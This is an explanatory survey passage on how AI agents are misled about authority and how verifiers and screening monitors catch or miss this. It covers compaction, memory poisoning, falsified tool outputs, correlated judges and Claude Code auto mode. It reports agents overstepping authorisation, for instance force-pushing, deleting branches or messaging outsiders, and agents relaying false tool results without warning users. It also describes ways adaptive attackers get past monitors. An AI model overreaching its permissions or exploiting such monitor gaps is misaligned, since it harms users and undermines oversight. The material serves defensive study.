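An agent's own software can also attribute a stranger's words to the user. When a long job fills the context, many agents compact it by having a model replace the earlier turns with a summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software put the summary where the user's latest message would normally be. Anything the summary included from a planted document therefore appeared to come from the user.

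Fei and colleagues measured the effect on Progent, a defence that reads the user's request and lists the actions the agent may take. The published version writes one list per session, but they had it write a new list for each request, because the agent finished only 12% of later tasks with a fixed list, compared with 68% with a new one. In one test, the user had named the account for a rent payment, and a planted notice gave a different account number as plain data. When Progent worked from the summary, its list allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the list and 59% with another. The list never allowed this when Progent worked from the user's own words. The models that wrote the summaries often marked planted commands as suspicious but rarely marked planted data, which looked like any other record.

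Fei and colleagues propose a defense based on provenance, a record kept outside the model of where each piece of text came from. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each of the user's messages on arrival and carries the messages unchanged through every compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but only the tagged messages determine what it may do. If a tag is wrong or a message is missing, the system permits nothing. Fei and colleagues reran 40 attacked episodes with this protection, and no attacker's action went through. However, if the user asks the agent to pay whatever an invoice states, the account number comes from the invoice, so the system has to authenticate the invoice's source separately.

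Summaries can also make a claim look like a fact, even when the original text honestly reported it as a claim. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) asked 11 models to approve or refuse 40 risky actions. Each action came with a note that it was authorised, and in some trials the note was also marked as unverified. Removing the mark raised the approval rate from 5% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5 14B and from 6% to 98.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Several small models approved most of the actions even with the mark.

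A warning that a claim is unverified can disappear without an attacker removing it. When Hu had five models compress such notes for storage in an agent's memory, the models left out that the claim was unverified in 36% to 90% of cases. An agent can therefore correctly record that the sender of the refund email claims to have approval, but a later step may read only that the refund is approved. Hu also tried telling the judging models to reject unverified claims. Some did so, some still approved risky actions, and others began to refuse legitimate requests. Most of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their approval rates may not apply to current systems. Regardless of the exact rates, Hu recommends that the software store a claim's verification status in a separate field attached to the claim, so that no model can drop it while shortening the text.

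### Permission that spreads without an attacker

Agents also treat real permissions as broader than they are when nobody is lying to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user lets an assistant handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asks for something else. In one, an accounting director lets the assistant pull standard reports for a colleague, who then asks it to approve an expense. The researchers compared agents that had already handled one to ten routine requests from the colleague with agents that had handled none.

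| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out, no history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents carried out more than 91% of in-scope requests with or without the history of routine requests, so the history did not simply make them reluctant to act. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had designed the scenarios to test whether this history would tempt agents to overreach, but the agents overreached less with it, apparently because it helped them work out what the user had meant. An attacker who could influence those early exchanges might teach the agent the wrong scope. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise this danger but don't test it.

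Some of the errors are debatable. In one scenario, a manager tells the assistant it can "make or update tasks" for a colleague, and the scoring treats raising a task's priority as a violation. Many people would call that an update. In 82 of the 300 scenarios, the extra request is similarly close to what the user allowed and carries about the same risk. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too large for a few disputed labels to explain, but the absolute rates depend on which actions count as approved.

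An agent can also act as though permission for one request covers another in the same message. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague asks the assistant to do something the user has allowed and also to send a message to an outsider, which the user has not allowed. For example, a company's chief lawyer lets the assistant update case records for the legal staff. A paralegal then sends an email, with no forged approval, asking it to update a record and to tell an outside law firm that a contract clause is acceptable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%.

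An explicit boundary removed most of these errors. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed their approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent none, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a matching effect in *Overeager Coding Agents*. When their prompts no longer stated what the agent was allowed to do, the share of harmless coding tasks on which Claude Code overstepped rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. They regard this mainly as a problem for testing, because an agent with a written boundary can match its actions to the text without inferring what the user would want. Users therefore have good reason to write boundaries down, but an agent's good behaviour under a written boundary is weak evidence of how it will handle a case the user didn't foresee.

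*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models in several configurations on 286 tasks, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents still took actions the user had not authorised in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for the worst configuration of GLM 5.3. Giving the models more room to reason made almost no difference overall. On matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when they were exposed to malicious text (17.6%). The malicious text included both direct commands and attempts to distort the agent's view of its authority, so the 17.6% is not a success rate for forged approvals alone.

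Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This is only a correlation, since a model that asks may be more careful in other ways too. The simulated user was always available and always refused improper proposals, which makes asking look more effective than it would be with a busy person. Agents also can't be relied on to ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models sought permission less often than their own judgments about the same scenarios implied they should.

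Software can make the approval check compulsory for consequential actions. In the finance office, the payment tool could require a record in the company's approval system showing that the department head approved that amount for that recipient. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can separate every true approval from every false one, but with this requirement, a claim of approval in the claimant's email would no longer be enough to get the refund paid.

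## Falsified evidence and why a second check may repeat the first one's error

Requiring a record in the approval system protects the finance office only if the record is genuine. An agent or verifier relies on evidence to check an action, such as a tool output, a test result, a saved note or the company's written policy. If an attacker has falsified that evidence, sound reasoning from it leads to the wrong verdict. Suppose the assistant looks up the refund, finds a false entry showing the department head's approval, and pays. It has obeyed its user and followed the policy, and a second model that looks up the same entry will probably approve the payment too.

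### How often agents accept false tool outputs

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a second model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. The researchers altered only the part of each output that contained the answer. When the false answer was plausible, agents repeated it in 68.0% of trials with search, 40.1% with summaries and 35.5% with code.

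Trusting a tool is often reasonable, because a model uses one to find out what it doesn't know. The experimenters therefore looked separately at questions the model had already answered correctly without the tool. The false output still replaced the right answer in 56.4% of those trials with search, 26.8% with summaries and 33.5% with code. They also tested four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, with search only and found rates of 33% to 40%.

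The agents often had reason to doubt the result but passed it on anyway. When two Qwen models repeated a false calculation, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in about 90% of cases and contained the correct value in about two thirds. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user.

For calculations, six models repeated the false value in 40.2% of trials when it came from the code tool, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including which tools the model could call, so the source may not explain the whole gap. For search results, the source made little difference.

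Telling the agents to check conflicting results with further tool calls helped somewhat, lowering the rate from 40.2% to 30.4% with code and from 75.4% to 70.0% with search. The agents stayed about as accurate on genuine results.

An agent's user may see no sign that evidence was falsified. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test in which impostor servers replaced four genuine tool servers and returned some altered values. At least one wrong value reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks, but the benchmark still scored every task as a success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values.

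Most of these tasks were ordinary questions and calculations. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) studies a task closer to a safety judgment. Small open models investigated possible cyberattacks with the help of four detectors, and their accuracy fell sharply when one detector gave corrupted results.

### The arithmetic of a second check

A designer might respond by adding another check. How much it helps depends on whether the two checks miss the same attacks. Let p be the share of attacks that each check misses on its own, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share of attacks that both checks miss is

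P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

This follows from the definition of correlation. If two checks have the same miss rate p, the correlation between their misses is ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p)). The table gives the results for two checks that each miss 10% of attacks.

| Correlation between errors | Attacks both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
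| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 (for example, the same text misleads both) | 10% | 0% |

How strongly two checks' errors correlate depends on the attack as well as on the checks. Two models might rarely make the same ordinary mistake but both accept a well-made false record. An attacker who knows about both checks will look for text that misleads both, so a correlation measured on ordinary errors probably understates the danger.

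Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations among models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. (For two judges that each err 8% of the time, the formula above gives 7.4.)

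They also calculate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to, using the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the size of the panel and ρ is its average correlation. By this measure, those three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models, with a correlation of 0.21, are equivalent to 3.5. A more independent panel isn't always more accurate, though. A panel of six frontier models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

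### What makes checks independent

Using a different model for the second check may not help much, though it is the easiest change. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different companies shared errors about as much (0.42) as several Gemini models did (0.40). Even a judge of another design may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built only to output decisions.

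Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and documentation containing 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

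Checks can also differ in what they read. A verifier that never sees the attacker's text can't be misled by it directly, which is why some screening models receive no tool outputs. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies a similar idea to finished work by withholding the agent's own account of what it did from the component that writes the requirements. The verifier then runs tests and inspects files where it can, because the agent's record may leave out the final state of the system. If a check fails or can't run, the verifier reports "not verified".

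When evidence may be falsified, the most important difference between checks is where they get their facts. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) took 60 questions about company filings and replaced the relevant figure in each passage with a plausible wrong one. A small model answered each question five times. Its answers agreed with one another about as much as when it was given the genuine passages (59% compared with 55%), but its accuracy fell from 50% to zero. Asking the same model again therefore did not reveal the false figures.

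A check that looked for the answer's figure in the same altered passage caught 35% of the errors. It approved every answer that copied the false figure, because that figure was in the passage. A check against the original filing caught 77%. That is an upper bound, because the researchers gave this check the genuine passage, which a working system would have to find and authenticate.

The same thing happened in their working prototype without an attacker. A user asked about Nvidia's revenue, and the system answered with sample figures for AMD, another chipmaker. Its validator approved the answer because every number matched the system's notes.

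*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* similarly reports that testing the detectors' claims against evidence the detectors could not influence recovered most of the lost accuracy. But when that evidence was noisy, the method reproduced its errors. Likewise, a finance office that relies on its approval system must keep outsiders and the assistant from editing it, but that is easier than judging whether every email is true.

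A verifier also has to use the evidence it can reach. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes a falsified result that attached a correct number to the wrong group in an experiment. The number looked normal, so the agent could find the error only by using the data to work out which group the number belonged to. Agents earned no credit in that benchmark for noting that a result "may need verification", because such a note supplies no new evidence.

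### A verifier that reads the whole conversation

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) presents a verifier for customer-service agents. The verifier steps in only when the agent tries to change something, for example by booking or cancelling a flight. It reads the conversation, the company's policy and a checklist a language model wrote from that policy. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows the action or blocks it with a message explaining what is missing.

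The experimenters tested PolicyGuard on 50 simulated airline tasks and counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it correctly in all four trials. Each agent used its own model as the verifier. The success rate rose from 46% to 58% with GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When GPT-5.4 instead reviewed its own planned action with the same policy and checklist, its success rate rose only to 50%. A separate verifier can therefore do better than a self-check even with the same model and evidence, but the researchers made this comparison with only one model.

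They also tested false claims on the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 handled correctly in all four trials.

| False claim | Agent alone | With PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 100% |
| User says a supervisor approved the request | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| User says the required steps are already complete | 70.8% | 95.8% |
| Tool output says an administrator waived the checks | 66.7% | 91.7% |

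The agent did better with PolicyGuard in every row, but the false claims lowered the unprotected agent's score by at most two of the 24 tasks. Most of its failures were ordinary policy errors that it also made when nobody was deceiving it. With PolicyGuard, the false supervisor approval lowered the score by three tasks. The test is therefore stronger evidence that a verifier reduces ordinary errors than that it resists forged approvals. The false claims were also fixed in advance, so the results don't cover an attacker who adapts.

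With the altered tool outputs, an action that changed the database went through in two of 96 trials with PolicyGuard and 11 of 96 without it. Kang and colleagues examined the two PolicyGuard cases and found that the false waiver caused neither. The verifier had explicitly rejected the waiver in one case and made an unrelated mistake about eligibility in the other.

PolicyGuard is instructed to trust only values that tool results confirm, which helps against a lying user but not against a falsified tool result. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that its resistance to altered tool outputs may be specific to the text they tested. They advise developers to give the verifier typed data and free text separately, with the free text marked as untrusted. In a booking record, for example, the fare class is typed data with a fixed set of values, while a notes field can contain anything. They also advise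 that the verifier block the action if it is unclear what authority a field has. This advice is sensible, especially if code enforces the labels, but Kang and colleagues did not test it.

Some of PolicyGuard's errors in the main tests came from accepting false statements from the agent. One verifier accepted that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and another accepted that a flight existed on the requested date. The airline's simulated database rejected both transactions because it checked the actual balance and timetable.

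The researchers compared the checklist with the airline's policy and found that even the checklist omitted one of 43 requirements and gave the wrong baggage allowance for some passengers. PolicyGuard also reads the original policy, which limits the effect of these errors. The verifier added about a cent to the cost of each task and made tasks 13 to 45 seconds longer on average, depending on the model.

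Hiding the conversation from the verifier did not work. In a version without the checklist, the verifier approved no changes in 104 trials of tasks that required one, because it could no longer see whether the customer had agreed. It therefore needed access to the conversation, even though an attacker can put a false claim there.

### False policies saved in memory

Many agents save notes in a long-term memory and read them in later sessions. An attacker who gets a false statement into that memory doesn't need to be present when the agent acts on it. The agent may also repeat the same error in checks made weeks apart, because it reads the same note each time.

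*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack, called memory poisoning, with 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. In one example, a network document falsely describes entering one's password on an outside website as standard procedure. The agent saves this as network policy and may repeat it when someone asks about the network in a later session.

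The table shows how often each agent saved the false content and, when it did, how often that content affected a later session.

| What the attacker planted | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: later effect | Hermes: saved | Hermes: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeated claim | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
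| False fact or policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| False procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that affected a later session, which for a false fact or policy was 27% with Hermes and 0.5% with OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so their design probably explains the difference. Hermes saves information more freely and adds its saved notes to its standing instructions at the start of each session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it. With Hermes, a stranger's statement can therefore end up among the text the model has most reason to trust, much as a summary can put planted text where the user's message belongs.

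The best of the four injection detectors that Dash and colleagues tried, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, records or procedures. It flagged 1% of harmless texts. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not improve it.

Dash and colleagues therefore recommend that developers specify narrowly what the agent should save to memory, record where each note came from, and quarantine notes from untrusted sources. OpenClaw's lower rates support the advice to save less, but the researchers didn't test the other two measures. Their results come from a single model, and in the email, Slack and web tasks they gave the agent the planted text directly, so rates in real use could differ.

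### Comparing each step with the user's request

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use memory as a defense in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*. Their system, ShadowMem, keeps notes on a task, separate from the agent's. Before each action, one component updates these notes with the user's original intent, any suspicious content and any match with known attacks. Another reads the notes and decides whether to allow the action. Both use Qwen3-4B, a small model the researchers trained for these two jobs.

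The defence ShadowMem was tested in simulated banking and Slack workspaces. The hardest attack planted text in several tool outputs during a task and adapted it to what the agent was doing. It succeeded in 93% to 98% of trials without a defence, depending on the agent's model, and in none with ShadowMem. In one case, the user had asked only for the contents of a web page, and the planted text presented a made-up code as official company policy to justify sending a phishing message. ShadowMem blocked the message because it was unrelated to the user's request.

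With no attack under way, the ShadowMem defence lowered GPT-4o-mini's task completion rate only slightly, from 62.2% to 59.5%. Llama 3.3's rate fell by a similar amount, and Qwen3's did not fall. Checking a task used about 3,400 to 4,800 extra tokens on the small model.

When the researchers removed the record of the user's intent from the GPT-4o-mini system, the average success rate across five attacks rose from 0.7% to 7.5%, and the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks. Training also mattered. With an untrained Qwen3-4B, almost no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 5.4% of its ordinary tasks because ShadowMem blocked nearly everything.

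These attacks tried to make the agent do something the user hadn't asked for, so a comparison with the user's intent was well suited to catching them. As with reasoning hijacking, this comparison would probably help less against false evidence about the task itself, such as a wrong account number for a refund the user did request. Wang and colleagues did not test this case and left memory poisoning out of scope.

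Their tests with a malicious user suggest how such evidence could get past ShadowMem. In those tests, ShadowMem reduced the success rate of a multi-step attack from 100% to 8.3%, but an adaptive attacker that could read ShadowMem's notes and its reasons for each refusal raised the rate to 25.0%. The test set was small because the researchers had used 206 of their 247 attack tasks for training.

In one successful attack, the user wanted to delete a confidential document and falsely claimed that approved copies existed elsewhere. Nothing in the agent's record of the task contradicted the claim, so ShadowMem accepted it. To verify the claim, ShadowMem would have needed to look where the copies were supposed to be.

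## Screening models and what they should be allowed to read

The designer of a screening model such as ShadowMem must decide what the model may read. If it reads everything the agent read, text that deceived the agent can deceive it too. But if it reads only the proposed action, it can't distinguish a refund the employee asked for from one that nobody asked for.

### Rules, classifiers and reasoning models

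The simplest automatic check is a fixed rule, such as one that blocks every payment above £500. Rules are fast and predictable, and persuasive wording doesn't affect them, but they cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw. A classifier, such as an injection detector, sorts text into categories it learned in training. It handles unfamiliar wording better, but its categories may have nothing to do with whether an action is permitted. A reasoning model reads a policy written in ordinary language, the request and any evidence, then works out whether the policy allows the action.

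Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether such checks allow authorised operations and block unauthorised ones. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with one fixed operation and four sets of evidence, two that made the operation lawful and two that made it forbidden. For example, an employee might be authorised to issue a refund until the company withdraws that authority. A check that always allows or always blocks therefore gets half the cases wrong.

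On the 160 test cases, the classifier Qwen3Guard, which screens for fixed categories of harmful content, allowed all 80 lawful operations but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, got all 160 right. The models also differed in size and instructions, so the test doesn't prove that reasoning caused the better results.

Safeguard did much worse on a second set of 1,215 requests, taken from public examples for two access-control systems. It refused 174 of the 767 lawful requests, while Qwen3.5-27B refused ten and wrongly approved one request. Requiring both models to agree removed that wrong approval but blocked 171 lawful requests.

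A check can also look strict because it is malfunctioning. In one set-up, a smaller Qwen model let through none of the 80 forbidden operations, but in 58 of those cases the software couldn't read the model's answer and blocked the operation by default. Only ten of the 80 lawful operations went through. When the experimenters forced the answers into the right format, 71 lawful operations went through and still no forbidden ones. The number of attacks blocked therefore means little without the number of harmless actions allowed.

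Nobody had falsified the evidence in these tests. They show that a capable model can interpret permissions when it has reliable information about them.

### More context and more exposure

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how extra context affects a judge that can block a coding agent's actions. In 102 tasks, a user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When the judge read only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the judge blocked 52.0% of the harmless twins. When it read the whole dialogue, including shortened tool outputs, harm fell to 17.6%, but the judge blocked 61.8% of the twins.

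An attacker can also place text in that dialogue. In *Same Model, Different Hat*, McCauley and Schulz (2025) reported that they misled the judge model in Guardrails, a set of safety tools from OpenAI.

In Chrome, Google uses a model called the User Alignment Critic to compare each action the browser agent proposes with the user's goal and veto those that don't fit. The critic receives only metadata about the action, without any unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. Google argues that the critic has less context but also a simpler job. Google Cloud describes the same design and promises that the critic will veto the action if an injection hijacks the agent. That promise is too strong, because a page that deceives the agent still influences which action it proposes, and some harmful actions look like what the user wanted.

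### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked the user for approval before most of these actions, but in auto mode a screening model answers most of those requests instead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, explains the design in detail. Anthropic calls the screening model a classifier, but it is a general Claude model with written instructions, so it belongs with the reasoning models.

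Anthropic built auto mode mainly to stop overreach, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than its user would approve. In incidents the company logged, one agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The designers tuned the screening model to overreach and honest mistakes, although a block also stops an action that an attacker prompted.

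Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent first lists the branches, which a fixed rule allows because reading can't change anything. Edits to files inside the project also skip the screening model, because the user can review them later in the version history. Nearly everything else goes to the screening model, including commands, web requests and calls to outside services. Auto mode also suspends any user permission rule known to let arbitrary code run without review.

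The list of branches comes back as a tool output, and an injection detector scans it before the agent reads it. If the detector flags anything, the software adds a warning to be suspicious and return to the user's request. The agent still reads the text, so this layer works only if the agent heeds the warning.

The agent then proposes to delete branches on the shared server. The screening model first runs as a fast filter, giving a single yes or no under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning in writing. It checks the action against the rules for blocking, then the exceptions, then what the user intended. Only the final instruction differs between the two passes, so the system can reuse most of the computation. Here the model blocks the deletion because the request was vague, the action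 is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

The agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. The software prompts the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

An agent can also delegate part of a job to a subordinate agent, or subagent. Inside the subagent, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, as a summary does after compaction, so whatever the main agent asked for appears authorised. The screening model therefore checks the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's request, and can refuse it. When the work comes back, the screening model also reviews the subagent's full list of actions, because the subagent may have read hostile text along the way. If this review finds a problem, it only attaches a warning to the result.

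### What the screening model does not read

Auto mode's screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the tool outputs and everything the agent wrote to explain itself.

It removes the explanations because an agent that has talked itself into an action could talk the screening model into it too, for example by asserting that the user had implicitly agreed. It removes the tool outputs because text from strangers normally enters through them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The screening model never reads the file, but it sees an upload of passwords that the user didn't request and can block it for that reason alone. In the finance office, a model with these inputs would never see the email's claim about the department head, only the employee's instruction and a proposed payment.

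When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the model did worse on the overreach cases, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and includes more of the agent's own account. When Anthropic removed the user's messages and left only the tool calls, the model caught the most dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. PolicyGuard failed in the same way when its designers hid the conversation from it. Anthropic gave no figures for its comparisons, so the size of each effect is unknown.

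A screening model that doesn't see tool outputs can't check what the agent learned from them. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a particular numbered job, the screening model can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. In another example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent can run a command that reports whether a code repository is public, but the screening model won't see the answer, so the user may have to state it. Similarly, if a finance office's agent found a genuine approval in the company's records, the screening model wouldn't see it and might block a proper payment.

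Like ShadowMem, this design would probably miss a wrong account number for a refund the user did request, because nothing in the screening model's input contradicts the number. Anthropic relies on the layers in combination, so an attack has to get past the injection detector, mislead the agent, and still produce an action that looks authorised to a model that never read the attack. This makes it harder to steal passwords but does much less to prevent a changed account number.

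### How much gets through

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions allowed (of 52) | Data thefts allowed (of 1,000) |
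|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the fast filter flags. It can release a harmless action but can't catch a dangerous one that the filter missed, so adding it can only raise the number of misses. In return, the whole system blocks about one harmless action in 250, compared with one in 12 for the filter alone. The difference between the rows shows that about ten of the 17 percentage points of missed overreaching actions are ones that the filter flagged and the reasoning stage then released.

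The 17% comes from very few cases. Anthropic doesn't state the count, but nine misses in 52 would be 17.3%. (The filter's 6.6% matches no whole number out of 52, so the percentages may be averages over repeated runs, in which case nine is approximate.) The Wilson interval is a standard way to find which true rates are reasonably compatible with such a count. If p is the observed miss rate, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

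(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For nine misses in 52, this formula gives a range of 9.4% to 29.7%, so the screening model might miss as few as about one overreaching action in 11 or as many as three in ten. The range for the data thefts is narrower, at 4.4% to 7.3%, but those cases were artificial.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. It applies to overreach in general only if the 52 cases are representative, and they can't include overreach that nobody noticed.

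### Consent that does not cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's consent as covering the action. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a set of code changes awaiting review), and the agent proposes a force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared code. The screening model identifies the force-push as dangerous but treats the cleanup request as permission for it. It can also treat approval of one action as permission for a similar action later. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

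This would explain why the reasoning stage allows actions that the fast filter flagged, since that stage checks for the user's consent after finding danger. Withholding tool outputs can't prevent the error, because the user's own words mislead the model.

Vague requests make the problem worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the target, scope or risk of the action unspecified. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the screening model doesn't review. Among the 160 actions it did review, it allowed 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% to the very different workloads.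 Neither figure is a general miss rate for auto mode, but a user who writes vague requests should expect a rate above 17%.

Anthropic has since made the rules on consent stricter. According to its November 2026 documentation, a user who wants to lift a block must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. Telling the agent that it can force-push is not enough, but also naming the branch can lift the block. The permission covers one action unless the user grants standing permission. This resembles binding, except that a model enforces it by interpreting the conversation, whereas software could compare an approval with the exact command.

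The same weakness affects prohibitions. If the user says not to publish any changes, the screening model rereads that instruction in the conversation before each action, but the instruction can be lost when the software compacts the conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any boundary that must hold. It has also set the screening model to block some actions by default even if the user consents to them, such as sending code or secrets to an outsider. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

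### Changes to auto mode during 2026

Auto mode is now the default for new terminal sessions on every plan, and Claude Sonnet 5 has replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the usual screening model. The March rates therefore apply to an older system.

The screening model now also reads CLAUDE.md, a project file with standing instructions for the agent, so the protection it provides depends partly on who can edit that file. Anthropic guards against a related risk by ignoring auto-mode settings stored in the project's own folder, since a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own permissions. Anthropic says Claude Code removes tool outputs from the requests it sends to the screening model, but that statement doesn't cover a newer form of review that runs on the server as part of the agent's own requests.

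If the screening model returns no verdict, Claude Code fails closed.

The most useful change is to give the screening model facts that the software has checked itself. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, the software checks whether there is any and passes the result to the model. It also checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination. These facts restore part of the information the model lost when it stopped receiving tool outputs, and they give an outsider little opportunity to insert text meant to persuade it.

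Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports some evidence that this helped. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic added the new facts and some rules on handling data, the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. In another test, auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 plainly dangerous commands, far more than human reviewers did.

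In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode stops attacks, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with every permission check switched off. The attacks were also optimised against an older Claude model, not against auto mode. The results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, are better evidence for screening in general. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions.

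### Showing the judge what a command does

Some harm comes from the program that a command starts, so it isn't visible in the request or the command. Wu and colleagues built Caper to show the judge that harm. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, with no network access, and records what changes. The judge reads a report of the effects, typically under a kilobyte. If the judge approves, Caper keeps the changed copy. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason.

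On the paired tasks with hidden damage, the report helped the same judge far more than extra dialogue had. When the judge read the whole dialogue, it allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of their harmless twins. With the report, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. When a model instead predicted the command's effects without running it, harm fell to 3.9%, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

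A judge that read only the command and the report did best, with 1.0% harm and no false blocks. It didn't need the conversation because the hidden damage in these tasks was wrong whatever the user had said. A judge screening payments would need it, because a payment has the same effect on the bank balance whether or not anyone approved it.

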